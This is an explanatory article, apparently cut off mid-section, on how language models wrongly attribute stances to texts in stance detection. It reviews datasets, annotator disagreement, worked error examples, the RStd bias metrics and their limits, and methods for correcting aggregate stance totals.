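# Hallucinated stance attribution: how language models invent a text's stance toward a target

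## Stance detection and the stance a model makes up

Stance detection is the task of deciding from a text whether its author is for or against a target, which the analyst picks in advance. The target can be a person, an organization, a policy, a movement or a claim. The label is "favor" if the text supports the target, "against" if it opposes the target, and "neutral" if it takes no discernible position. Texts that have nothing to do with the target also count as neutral.

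Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016), in *SemEval-2016 Task 6*, illustrate stance detection with the tweet "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup." With Jeb Bush as the target, the label is plainly favor. If the target is instead Donald Trump, another candidate in the lineup, a reader can still infer that the author is probably against him, although the tweet never mentions him.

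People use stance detection to learn what a large group thinks without asking them. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) surveys the applications. Fact-checkers look for claims that draw many denials, which may be an early sign that a claim is false. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities used stance detection to gauge reactions to vaccines and mask mandates. Political researchers use it to follow candidates and parties, and one group compared citizens' tweets with city council minutes in three Japanese cities. *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) adds advertising. In most of this work, analysts add up thousands of labels without examining any one of them closely. Random mistakes partly cancel out in the total, but mistakes that lean the same way for the same candidate bias it.

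Stance is a text's position toward a particular target, while sentiment is the text's general positive or negative tone. The two are easy to confuse, but they don't always match. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024), another survey, gives the example "I'm glad that Donald Trump lost the election", a happy sentence with a stance against Trump. An irritated text can likewise favor a target. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (Allaway and McKeown, 2020) reproduces a newspaper reader's comment that asks, with some irritation, why customers should have to help out the owners of restaurants and bars, and then brings up a living wage. Annotators labeled the comment as favoring a living wage and as against restaurant owners, so one comment can carry several stances at once.

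### Three standard datasets

Researchers test a model by comparing its answers with gold labels, which human annotators gave to the same texts. Most of these tests use one or more of three English-language datasets.

For the research competition SemEval-2016 Task 6, Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues collected tweets that ended in a hashtag that revealed a stance, such as #HillNo. They deleted the hashtag, asked at least eight people to judge the stance of what remained, and kept the tweets on which at least 60% of them agreed. The dataset has 4,870 tweets on six targets: atheism, the claim that climate change is a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, the legalization of abortion, and Donald Trump. Annotators could mark an author as neutral toward the target or say that the tweet gave no clue. They chose the neutral option for less than 1% of the tweets, so the organizers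 merged the two options into a single "neither" label. A "neither" label therefore almost always means that the tweet doesn't reveal the author's stance.

*P-Stance* (Li, Sosea and colleagues, 2021) is a larger and narrower dataset of 21,574 tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders from the 2020 US presidential campaign. Annotators could also answer "none", but had trouble agreeing on when to do so. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, averaged 0.60 with "none" included and 0.81 with only "favor" and "against". The team dropped the "none" tweets and kept the other two labels, though the survey by Zhang and colleagues lists three. Without neutral texts, the dataset can't be used to measure how often a model finds a stance in a text that has none.

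Allaway and McKeown built the VAST (Varied Stance Topics) dataset from reader comments on the *New York Times* debate pages. It has 23,525 examples on 5,634 topics, many of them near-duplicates such as "guns on campus" and "firearms on campus". Annotators produced only 350 neutral examples. Allaway and McKeown made 3,984 more by pairing comments with randomly chosen topics that shared no words with the comments' own topics. Most neutral examples in VAST therefore pair a topic with a comment about something else, which should be easier to recognize than a comment that discusses the topic without taking a side.

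The table gives one item for each label in use, with the longer texts in paraphrase.

| Dataset | Target | Text | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | Legalization of abortion | "The pregnant are more than walking incubators, and have rights!" | Favor |
| SemEval-2016 | Hillary Clinton | "Benghazi must be answered for #Jeb16" | Against |
| SemEval-2016 | Hillary Clinton | "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses." | Neutral |
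| P-Stance | Joe Biden | A student organizer is thankful that a woman will be vice president under Biden | Favor |
| P-Stance | Bernie Sanders | A tweet ridicules a meat tax and the paying off of all medical bills | Against |
| VAST | Medical websites | A reader likes being able to look up health issues online | Favor |
| VAST | Immigration | A reader complains that tax dollars support "illegal aliens" | Against |
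| VAST | Home schoolers | The same comment about looking up health issues online | Neutral |

The correct stance label depends as much on the wording of the target as on that of the text. Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues point out that the correct label for the "walking incubators" tweet would be "against" if the target were the pro-life movement.

### Asking a model and scoring its answers

Older stance classifiers needed labeled training texts, usually for each target separately, which is impractical when there are thousands of possible targets. In zero-shot use, a system labels texts about a target without any labeled examples for that target. With a large language model, the user usually supplies only an instruction and the text.

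The instruction is called a prompt. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical one, which contains a one-sentence explanation of stance detection, the text, and a question about the text's attitude toward the target, with favor, against and neutral as the permitted answers. A chain-of-thought prompt also gets the model to write out its reasoning. Li and colleagues did this by putting four solved examples, each with a written explanation, before the question. Strictly speaking, a prompt with solved examples is no longer zero-shot. The explanation the model then writes for its label is called its rationale.

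Two scores come up constantly. Recall is the share of texts with a given gold label that the model labels correctly. Suppose that 100 tweets have the gold label against and the model marks 60 of them against: recall for that label is 60%. Recall alone would reward a model that answered against every time, so researchers combine it with precision, the share of the model's against answers that are right. If the model answered against 80 times in all, and 60 of those were correct, precision is 75%. The F1 score merges the two:

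F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that comes to about 67%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On VAST the average covers all three labels, but on SemEval-2016 and P-Stance, by convention, it covers only favor and against. In that case, correctly labeling a neutral tweet doesn't directly raise the score, but labeling it favor still lowers the score by reducing precision on favor.

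Chain-of-thought prompting had mixed effects on these scores. In tests by Li and colleagues on the SemEval tweets, it raised the macro-F1 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo from 52.8 to 67.6 but lowered that of Meta's LLaMA-2-70b-chat from 60.1 to 58.7. Newer models have long since replaced both.

An earlier experiment measured how well sentiment predicts stance. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had people label the SemEval tweets for positive or negative language. To simulate a system that reads sentiment perfectly, they converted these labels to stance, treating positive as favor and negative as against, or the reverse, whichever worked better for each target. Averaged over five targets, this system's F1 was 53.1, compared with 40.1 for always guessing the target's more common stance and 58.0 for a simple classifier trained on sequences of words and letters.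 Sentiment therefore helps predict stance, but even a system that reads it perfectly gets many tweets wrong.

### A tweet about circumcision

In the appendix to their paper, Li and colleagues print an answer that went wrong in a more interesting way than a misread tone. The tweet, from the SemEval data, begins "A prochoice advocate but circumcise ur baby?" It goes on to call that person a hypocrite, with an expletive, and ends with the hashtags #circumcision and #humanrights. The target is the legalization of abortion, and the gold label is against. The model answered favor. (Li and colleagues tested both GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70b-chat and don't identify which of them produced this answer.)

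The rationale accurately describes the tweet as a criticism of someone who is pro-choice yet supports circumcision, and accurately concludes that the author has a negative attitude to circumcising babies. It then includes the clause "Since the author is prochoice" and infers that the author must favor legal abortion. The inference is reasonable if the premise is true, but nothing in the tweet supports the premise. The pro-choice advocate is the person the author calls a hypocrite, and the model attributed that person's opinion to the author.

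A careful reader can tell only that the tweet's author objects to infant circumcision and thinks it is inconsistent with a belief in choice. An opponent of abortion might write this to embarrass the other side, and a supporter of abortion rights might write it because they think the principle should protect babies' bodies too. The annotators' choice of "against" is therefore open to argument. But even if "neutral" were the better label, the model's answer of "favor" would still fail, because it rests on a premise that the model supplied.

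In another example from the same appendix, a sarcastic tweet says equality is when the police bury a domestic violence accusation against a female sports star "too". The target is the feminist movement, and the gold label is "against". The model treated the tweet as a sincere complaint about unequal treatment and answered "favor".

### Naming the error

Li, Zhao and colleagues wrote about biased stance labels in their 2024 preprint and published the work in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. In the published version, they discuss the two tweets above and write that on some controversial topics language models "generate hallucinations due to their preferences". In AI research, a hallucination usually means output that reads as confident and fluent but has no basis, which describes the circumcision case well. But two examples can't establish that the models' preferences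 are the cause.

Hallucinated stance attribution is the error of assigning a text a stance that the text does not support, usually with a rationale that presents the stance as supported. It differs from the more familiar hallucination, an invented fact about the world, in how it is checked. If a model states that a senator voted for a bill that she opposed, the error can be checked against the voting record. A stance label has to be checked against the words of the text, not the author's actual views. Even if the author of the circumcision tweet is firmly pro-choice, and the model's statement about the author is therefore true, the attribution is still hallucinated because the tweet gives no grounds for it.

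The error has three suspected sources. The first is tone, where the model infers favor from positive language or against from negative language. The second is association, where the text contains a party name, group or phrase that often goes with a certain stance, and the model assigns that stance to the text. The third is the model's own preference about the target, which it may read into the text. Li and colleagues illustrate tone and preference with a sentence that says the climate has always changed and cheerfully urges people to stop worrying and focus on "real progress". Its stance toward the claim that climate change is a real concern is against. A model that relied on tone might answer favor because the sentence sounds enthusiastic. A model with a preference for taking climate change seriously might also answer favor, by attributing that preference to the sentence.

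The circumcision tweet helps a little in explaining why the model answered "favor". The tweet's tone is furious, so a model relying on tone would have answered "against", which is the gold label. The remaining explanations are association and preference, and both lead to "favor". The tweet contains the word "prochoice", which normally accompanies support for legal abortion, and that association might be enough to produce the answer in a model with no leaning on abortion. A model that did lean toward legal abortion could have given the same label and rationale.

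## When a stance can fairly be inferred from indirect text

A reader can infer a stance without inventing it. Many texts that people want to analyze never name the target. Mohammad and colleagues found that about 28% of the SemEval tweets about Hillary Clinton contain neither "Hillary" nor "Clinton", and that about 67% of those about the legalization of abortion contain none of the words "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice". One tweeter plans to vote for "Monica Lewinsky's Ex-boyfriends Wife". A model that used only the literal words would miss that this person supports Clinton. Stance detection therefore needs inference, and anyone who calls a stance invented has to say where fair inference ends.

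### The instructions for the SemEval tweets

The SemEval annotators had to choose which of several statements about the tweeter's stance was "most likely to be true". The questionnaire, which Mohammad and colleagues print in full, lists five grounds for choosing "favor". The tweet could support the target outright, support someone or something aligned with it, or oppose someone or something else in a way that implied support for the target. It could also take no side on anything but contain information that let the annotator infer support. Finally, it could echo another person's favorable stance, for instance in a quotation, retweet or news story. The grounds for choosing "against" mirrored these.

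The rule about echoes assigns a stance even to tweets from which, in the questionnaire's words, "we cannot infer the tweeters stance". A tweet that merely quotes a bishop's condemnation of abortion would be labeled against, whatever the tweeter thinks of the bishop. In contrast, the prompt in an evaluation from October 2026, discussed at the end of this section, instructs models to answer neutral if a text merely reports information. A model that followed that prompt on the SemEval tweets would lose points on tweets like the one quoting the bishop.

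The standard for neutral was much stricter. The tweet had to contain some sign that the tweeter was neutral, and showing neither support nor opposition wasn't enough. That helps explain why annotators almost never chose neutral.

On average, 73.1% of a tweet's annotators chose its most popular stance label. The organizers then removed the 28% of tweets that fell below a 60% agreement threshold, which raised the average to 81.85%, so nearly one in five annotator answers in the published data still differs from the gold label. Some of the removed tweets were too vague or ungrammatical to judge, and a model is presumably most likely to invent a stance for these. An analyst who runs a model on new tweets has no such filter, so the model's input will include these unclear tweets too.

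### What the neutral examples test

People, too, infer stances from texts that barely touch on the target when they are asked to choose one. For VAST, a dataset of newspaper comments, annotators saw each comment with an automatically extracted topic. They could choose a stance toward the topic or correct the topic if it made no sense. They corrected it only 30% of the time and otherwise tended to choose a stance, even toward a topic as vague as "everyone". Allaway and McKeown identify stances inferred toward overly general or half-relevant topics as the most common cause of disagreement between annotators. Agreement was 75%, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.427, well below P-Stance's 0.60 with the "none" option included.

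Most of VAST's neutral examples are artificial pairs of a comment and a random topic. Allaway and McKeown made them from the examples whose topics annotators had accepted or corrected, replacing each topic with a probability of one half. Neutral is the correct label for nearly all of these pairs, but a comment about private prisons could still be paired with a topic like "for-profit jails", because the ban on shared words wouldn't exclude it.

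A model can label these pairs correctly just by detecting the change of subject. It is more likely to invent a stance for a comment that discusses the target without taking a side, but VAST has few such comments.

Motyka and Piasecki (2024), in *Target-phrase Zero-shot Stance Detection*, measured how much the difference matters. They estimate that only about 9% of VAST's neutral examples are genuine, including 45 in the test set. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, on the full training set and tested it without the artificial neutral examples. The model found 22% of the genuine neutral texts, and only 5% of its neutral answers were right. When they also removed the artificial examples from the training set, leaving only 114 neutral texts, the model found 27%, and 40% of its neutral answers were right. Motyka and Piasecki acknowledge that 45 texts are too few for precise estimates,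 but a good neutral score on VAST is still weak evidence that a model can recognize a neutral text about the target.

A Chinese dataset, ZS-CSD, comes closer to testing that. In *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection*, Ding, He and colleagues (2025) collected conversations from the social media platform Weibo. Three expert annotators read each conversation and picked one or two targets it dealt with. Other annotators then labeled the stance of the last message, using the earlier messages as context. The neutral label covers both irrelevant messages and those that neither support nor oppose the target, but even an irrelevant message belongs to a conversation in which the target came up.

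### A test in three steps

None of these annotation schemes gives a general rule for telling a fair inference from an invented stance. Three questions, asked in order, do most of the work:

1. Does the text bear on the target? It needn't name the target, but the link has to rest on the text and on public facts, such as who was running in an election.
2. Does the text commit its author to a position on the target? One way to check is to ask whether the author could deny holding the position without taking back anything in the text.
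3. Would a reader who did not know the author's camp agree? If a sincere supporter and a sincere opponent of the target could both have written the text, it doesn't settle the stance.

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the label should be neutral. The tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican lineup passes when the target is Donald Trump. Trump was in the lineup, the word "only" implies that the author has a low opinion of everyone else in it, and it's hard to imagine a Trump supporter writing the sentence. It's fair for the inference to use knowledge about the target, and it doesn't require guessing what sort of person the author is.

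The circumcision tweet passes the first question but fails the second, since its author could be on either side of the abortion debate. By this test the right label is neutral, and the gold label "against" is an inference that goes beyond what the words establish. The annotators may have relied on the rule about opposing someone aligned with the target, since the tweet attacks a pro-choice advocate. But that rule also requires the attack to reveal opposition to the target, and accusing one advocate of inconsistency doesn't reveal opposition to the position she or he defends.

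The test is stricter than the question SemEval annotators answered, which asked for the most likely stance. Suppose that 80% of the people who mock pro-choice hypocrisy on Twitter oppose legal abortion. "Against" would then be a good guess for the circumcision tweet, and an analyst who needs only a rough total might accept it. But the guess rests on what similar people usually think, so supporters of legal abortion who write such tweets would always be counted as opponents.

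A more principled objection is that hiding the author's camp from the reader discards useful evidence. This follows from the view of Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, that stance fundamentally belongs to the user. They distinguish a stance, which is generally a public statement of an evaluation, from an attitude, which is a private evaluation. They compare a single message's stance to the public statement and a user's stance to the private attitude, and they want models to draw on users' values, personality and moral outlook to infer stance.

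That is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a person thinks and other material about that person is available. It doesn't help with a single tweet from a stranger, where the model would have to guess the author's values from the same few words. Even a well-supported conclusion about the person shouldn't be recorded as the stance of one message.

### Disputed gold labels

The usual way to count invented stances is to count the texts with a neutral gold label that the model marked favor or against. Wrong gold labels can make this count too low or too high.

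Suppose that 100 tweets neither state nor imply a stance toward the target, but annotators wrongly labeled 10 of them "against". A model that correctly answers "neutral" for all 100 is marked as missing 10 stances, while a model that invents the same 10 stances as the annotators gets a perfect score.

Gold labels can also be neutral when they shouldn't be. Ding and colleagues examined 300 errors made by a model they trained on ZS-CSD and classed 29% as over-inference, meaning the model read too much into a few clues. (An error could fall into more than one category.) Their example comes from a conversation about a couple expecting a baby with a "super male" gene, and the target is disgust toward such babies. One user can't understand why the couple would have the baby. Another replies that some people simply love their children, healthy or not, and mentions a supposed study in which signals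 from such a baby increase the mother's love. The gold label is "neutral", on the ground that the second user is only offering an explanation, and the model answered "against". But the reply can also be read as a defense of the parents, in which case the model's answer was right.

A second Chinese case is just as debatable. The target, from another Weibo dataset, is the online bullying of a violent man's wife and daughter. The comment grants that the daughter is innocent and asks whether the four girls who were beaten weren't innocent too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MSME*, give the gold label as favor because they take the question to imply that the daughter should answer for what her father did. The comment certainly pushes back against sympathy for her, but the writer may not approve of the bullying. Someone could ask the same question because the victims were getting too little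 attention.

Agreement between annotators shows roughly how many labels are open to dispute. It was high on ZS-CSD, with a Cohen's kappa (which also corrects for chance) of 0.83, and much lower on VAST. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because annotators can share a habit of overreading. A small difference between two models' scores therefore can't show which model invents more stances. To find out, someone has to reread the texts on which the models and the gold labels disagree, and a sample of those on which they agree.

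### Missed stances

A model that answered neutral to every indirect text would never invent a stance, but it would miss stances that the text does support. In the opening example of *MSME*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, a tweeter is sick and tired of "someone who has 3 homes & a $$$book deal ranting about the rich." The target is Bernie Sanders, and the gold label is against. An unidentified model answered none. Its rationale was that the tweet expresses dissatisfaction with the unfair treatment of the wealthy but doesn't mention Sanders.

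Sanders, who campaigned against the power of the rich, was well known to own three homes and to have earned a lot of money from a book. A reader who knows this can see that the tweet applies to him and that "sick & tired" expresses a low opinion of him. Readers of any political camp would agree, so "against" is a fair inference. The model's rationale also gets the complaint wrong, because the tweet accuses a wealthy man of hypocrisy rather than defending the wealthy.

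A reader who knew nothing about Sanders's houses could sensibly have given the same answer, but scoring doesn't distinguish that caution from a mistake. Although the paper credits the tweet to SemEval-2016, Sanders is a target only in the paper's second dataset, P-Stance, which has no neutral label. If the tweet comes from P-Stance, "none" could never have counted as correct. An unsure model always does better on P-Stance by guessing a side, so a high score there may partly reflect the habit that produces invented stances elsewhere.

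Akash, Fahmy and Trabelsi (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?*, tested eight models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral families on texts that name the target and texts that don't. Scores were nearly always lower when the target was missing. When GPT-4o had to give the target and the stance in one answer, its macro-F1 for stance fell from 46.8 to 37.5 on a set of tweets and from 49.4 to 43.8 on VAST comments. Mistral-large's score on the tweets fell from 49.8 to 34.7.

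These figures probably overstate how hard it is to read an implicit stance, because the models also had to identify the target. For one text, the gold target was "permit to carry gun" and GPT-4o proposed "gun control". A correct stance toward gun control would then be the opposite of the gold label and count as an error. Another post objects that by someone's logic no alcoholic would get into heaven. Its gold target is gay rights, but GPT-3.5 proposed "Sinful behavior and heaven's eligibility", which is a fair summary of the post. Without the rest of the discussion, nothing in the post bears on gay rights, so a model given only the post would be correct to find no stance on them.

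An older result from Mohammad and colleagues avoids this problem. They gave their classifier the target, and its average F1 was 62.5 on tweets that expressed an opinion about the target itself and 37.9 on tweets that expressed an opinion about someone or something else. That 2016 classifier relied on sequences of words and letters and had no world knowledge, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to language models.

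### Newer models on both errors

Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested much newer models in the fall of 2026. They compared four general-purpose language models with Jev, a specialized model from the company TypeSafe AI that picks an answer from a fixed list. The models received definitions of the labels but no solved examples, and the team turned off the thinking that the general-purpose models can do before they answer. GPT-5.6 labeled up to 100 texts per request and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 25, which may have made them somewhat less accurate.

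On the 3,006 test examples of VAST, GPT-5.6 reached a macro-F1 of 78.08, Jev 77.92 and Claude Sonnet 5 74.51. In 2024, Motyka and Piasecki got a higher score, 81.1, by training RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, on VAST. They point out that a model that only receives a prompt has no chance to learn the biases of a dataset's annotators. Some of the points GPT-5.6 lost on VAST may therefore come from disagreement with the annotators rather than misreading.

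The Chinese conversations are more informative about invented stances. On the 2,584 test messages of ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 had a macro-F1 of 73.62 and confused favor with against only 35 times. Its F1 for favor and for against was higher than on VAST, but its F1 for neutral was only 58.67, compared with 82.05 on VAST. The two datasets differ in language and format, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the results are consistent with neutral texts being easy to recognize when they have nothing to do with the target and hard when they come from a discussion of it.

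Of GPT-5.6's 655 errors on ZS-CSD, 620 involved the neutral label. The appendix counts them without regard to direction, so it doesn't separate neutral messages that received a stance from stances that the model missed. The F1 scores make it possible to narrow this down. If T is the number of neutral messages that a model labeled correctly and E is the number of its errors that involve neutral, then

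F1 for neutral = 2T / (2T + E)

With an F1 of 0.5867 and E = 620, T is 440 for GPT-5.6. The same calculation gives 742 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the test set must contain at least 742 neutral messages, and GPT-5.6 must have given a stance to at least 302 of them. The test set can contain at most 1,060 neutral messages, the 440 that GPT-5.6 got right plus all 620 errors. These two limits give a range for how many neutral messages each model gave a stance to.

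| Model | Favor and against confused | Errors involving neutral | Neutral messages given a stance | Stances missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 35 | 620 | 302 to 620 | 0 to 318 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 101 | 609 | 201 to 519 | 90 to 408 |
| Jev | 373 | 702 | 236 to 554 | 148 to 466 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 462 | 711 | 176 to 494 | 217 to 535 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 275 | 803 | 0 to 318 | 485 to 803 |

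GPT-5.6 found a stance in at least 41% of the messages that the annotators considered neutral. The true figure is probably higher, since it would be 41% only if DeepSeek recognized every neutral message in the test set. The ranges are wide, but the differences between models are exact because all the models labeled the same messages. GPT-5.6 gave a stance to 101 more neutral messages than Claude Sonnet 5 did and missed 90 fewer stances. Compared with DeepSeek, it gave a stance to 302 more neutral messages and missed 485 fewer stances. An analyst who cares mainly about invented stances might therefore prefer DeepSeek, despite its much lower macro-F1 of 56.89.

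Some of these apparent inventions will be fair readings of messages whose gold label is debatable, such as the reply about loving one's children. The models also returned labels without rationales, so the results don't show what led them to a stance.

Ding and colleagues had run GPT-3.5 on the same test set with a different prompt, and it scored an F1 of 28.0 for favor, 38.9 for against and 53.8 for neutral. GPT-5.6 scored 82.7, 79.5 and 58.7. It was much better than GPT-3.5 at telling support from opposition, but only slightly better at recognizing a message that takes no side.

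## Measuring the errors over a whole dataset

Whether a model's mistakes cancel out in a total depends on which labels it confuses. The table shows results for a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts about one target.

| Gold label | Texts | Model: favor | Model: against | Model: neutral | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor | 300 | 270 | 15 | 15 | 90% |
| Against | 300 | 90 | 180 | 30 | 60% |
| Neutral | 400 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 30% |
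| All | 1,000 | 560 | 275 | 165 | |

Equal numbers of these texts support and oppose the target, so true net support (the share of favor minus the share of against) is zero. The model labels 56.0% of the texts favor and 27.5% against, a net support of 28.5 points. Most of the error, 21 points, comes from texts against the target, because the model labels 90 of them favor and 30 neutral. Neutral texts add another 12 points, because the model labels 200 of them favor and only 80 against. The model also mislabels 30 favor texts, which reduces the error by 4.5 points.

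This is not visible in the F1 scores, which are nearly equal at 62.8 for favor and 62.6 for against. The model finds nearly all the favor texts but also labels many others as favor, and it misses a large part of the against texts. The low precision on favor happens to lower F1 about as much as the low recall on against does.

### The spread of recall across labels

To detect this kind of imbalance, Li and colleagues calculate RStd, the standard deviation of recall across the stance labels. If there are K labels with recalls r₁ to r_K, and r̄ is the average of those recalls, then

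RStd = √( [(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²] / K )

In the example, the recalls of 90%, 60% and 30% average 60%, so they differ from the average by 30, 0 and −30 points. The squares of these differences average 600, so RStd is the square root of 600, or 24.5 points. A model with the same recall on every label scores 0. The highest possible score with three labels is 47.1, for a model with 100% recall on one or two labels and 0% on the rest.

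Recall is a better measure here than a simple count of each answer because it doesn't depend on how many texts have each label. The SemEval tweets about Hillary Clinton, for example, include 565 against her and 163 for her, so even an accurate model should answer "against" far more often than "favor".

Li and colleagues took the measure from research on multiple-choice tests, where models tend to choose options in certain positions. Shuffling the options makes the position of the right answer unrelated to the question's difficulty, so unequal recall across positions is good evidence that a model favors some of them. Unequal recall across stance labels is weaker evidence of a preference, because neutral texts may be harder to recognize than texts that take a side.

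Li and colleagues average RStd in two ways. Bias-SSC is meant to capture the sentiment-stance correlation. To calculate it, they sort the texts by positive, neutral and negative sentiment, calculate RStd within each group and average the three results. They used human sentiment labels for the SemEval tweets and had GPT-4 label the other two datasets. Bias-TPB is meant to capture target preference bias, and is the average of the RStd values for the individual targets. With a plain prompt on the SemEval tweets, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a Bias-SSC of 27.13 and a Bias-TPB of 22.64, so the invented model above is about as unbalanced as a real one from that period.

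Neither Bias-SSC nor Bias-TPB isolates the cause it is named after. Suppose the invented model had recalls of 90%, 60% and 30% on positive texts, and the same recalls on neutral and negative ones. The tone of a text would then not affect the model's recalls, but its Bias-SSC would still be 24.5. Similarly, a model that answers "favor" too readily about every target gets a high Bias-TPB even if it prefers none of them.

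VAST has only about four examples per topic, too few to calculate recall for each topic, and the figure that Li and colleagues report for it as Bias-TPB is a single RStd for the whole dataset. That figure doesn't measure preferences for particular targets, but it provides a baseline for Bias-SSC. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the overall RStd was 28.44 and Bias-SSC was 28.70, so nearly all of its supposed sentiment bias was there before anyone sorted the texts by sentiment. For LLaMA-2-70b-chat, sorting raised the figure from 7.76 to 16.87, which suggests that its recalls varied with tone or with something that accompanies tone.

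Scores from different datasets aren't comparable either. P-Stance has only two labels, so RStd is half the difference between their recalls. GPT-3.5-Turbo's Bias-TPB of 5.43 on P-Stance means its recalls for favor and against differed by about 11 points on average. The much higher figure on SemEval also includes recall for the neutral label.

### How Li and colleagues checked the measure

To test whether unequal numbers of texts distort Bias-SSC, Li and colleagues drew 200 SemEval tweets for each combination of sentiment and gold label. Bias-SSC was 27.34 on this rebalanced sample and 27.13 on the original data.

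The two figures had to be close because a random draw from the tweets labeled "against" has the same expected recall as the full set, so rebalancing can change RStd only by chance. The check confirms that the arithmetic works as intended, but it can't show that the measure captures bias. The 200 draws must also have included repeats, since by the paper's percentages only about 71 SemEval tweets combine neutral sentiment with the label "against".

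The other check compared the bias measures with accuracy. Across 97 groups of results, the correlation with F1 was −0.40 for Bias-SSC and −0.53 for Bias-TPB. Li and colleagues conclude that stance bias makes stance detection worse and is therefore worth reducing.

Part of this correlation is built in, because RStd and F1 both depend on recall. A model whose recalls average 90% can have an RStd of at most 14 points, which it reaches with recalls of 100%, 100% and 70%. If the recalls average 60%, RStd can be as high as 43 points. Accurate models therefore have a low RStd whether or not bias makes other models inaccurate. Even taken at face value, the correlations account for only 16% and 28% of the variation in F1.

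The 97 groups are also far from independent. They include the same models on the same texts with different prompts, as well as both results for single targets and averages over those targets. One table used in the calculation presents results for P-Stance, but its numbers are identical to the SemEval results. The paper's very small p-values assume independent observations, so they overstate the evidence.

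Several of the VAST figures differ between tables. For LLaMA-2 with the plain prompt, Bias-SSC is 16.87 in one table and 23.87 in another, and Bias-TPB is either 7.76 or 17.76. For GPT-3.5-Turbo with solved examples, Bias-TPB is either 8.40 or 18.40. Differences of exactly 7 and 10 look like typing errors, and the detailed results in the appendix support the lower values. The correction method that Li and colleagues propose has a Bias-SSC of 19.89 with LLaMA-2 on VAST, which is better than the plain prompt only if 23.87 is the right figure.

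### Models that RStd can't tell apart

The next table compares the invented model with four others on the same 1,000 texts. True net support is zero throughout.

| Model | Recall: favor, against, neutral | RStd | Net support reported | Neutral texts given a stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90%, 60%, 30% | 24.5 | +28.5 | 70% |
| Its mirror image | 60%, 90%, 30% | 24.5 | −28.5 | 70% |
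| Weak only on neutral texts | 90%, 90%, 45% | 21.2 | 0 | 55% |
| Equal recalls, errors lean toward favor | 60%, 60%, 60% | 0 | +28.0 | 40% |
| Random guessing | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 | 67% |

The mirror image makes the same mistakes in the opposite direction and has the same RStd, because squaring the differences removes their sign. If one of these models were used for one candidate and its mirror image for the other, the comparison between the candidates would be off by 57 points even though the two models have the same RStd. The third model has no lean, since its mistakes are divided evenly between the two sides. It scores almost as badly as the first only because it often gets neutral texts wrong.

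The fourth model is the most troubling because it has a perfect RStd but nearly the same error in net support as the first. It labels 60% of the texts in each class correctly, but when it gets an against or neutral text wrong, it always labels it favor. RStd doesn't reflect this because it depends only on how many texts the model gets wrong in each class, not on which wrong label it gives them.

Random guessing also gives an RStd of 0, and GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to this on the SemEval tweets about atheism. With the plain prompt, its RStd was only 5.81 and its macro-F1 was 27.54, both its lowest for any SemEval target. Its recalls were similar because it did poorly on all three labels.

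Rare labels also inflate RStd. The SemEval data includes 26 tweets against the claim that climate change is a real concern, so classifying one more of them correctly raises recall for that label by almost 4 points. Any chance difference between recalls raises RStd above zero. A model with a true recall of 60% on every label would typically show an RStd of 4 or 5 points on this target. Bias-TPB gives such a target the same weight as one with hundreds of tweets for each label.

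RStd is still useful, because a high score is a good reason to look at the full table of labels. Anyone who publishes an RStd already has that table, and publishing it for each target would let readers calculate everything else. Where there's no room for it, three further results would cover most of what RStd misses.

- **The signed error in net support.** In the example it is +28.5 points. Comparing the signed errors for two targets comes closer to measuring a preference between them than averaging their RStds does.
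- **The share of neutral texts that received a stance, and which stance.** The example model gave a stance to 280 of 400 neutral texts, or 70%, and the stance was favor in 71% of those cases. This is the most direct count of invented stances, subject to the doubts about gold labels discussed earlier.
- **A confidence interval for each figure.** With 400 neutral texts, the 95% interval for that 70% runs from about 65% to 75%. For the RStd of 24.5 it runs from about 22 to 27. With 26 texts in a category, a recall of 50% could easily be 31% or 69%.

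### Correcting the totals

If an analyst knows how often a model makes each mistake, the mistakes can be removed from the totals without changing any individual label. Let F, A and N be the true shares of favor, against and neutral. With the error rates in the example, the model will report

favor = 0.90F + 0.30A + 0.50N

against = 0.05F + 0.60A + 0.20N

neutral = 0.05F + 0.10A + 0.30N

Suppose the analyst runs the same model on a new batch of texts about the same target and gets 48% favor, 37% against and 15% neutral. Solving the three equations gives true shares of 20%, 50% and 30%. Favorable texts lead by 11 points in the model's labels, but the texts against the target actually outnumber them by five to two.

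Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt this method to language models. It comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The original version has two categories. If p is the share of texts that the model labels favor, q₁ is its recall for favor and q₀ is the share of other texts that it correctly doesn't label favor, then

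true share of favor = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

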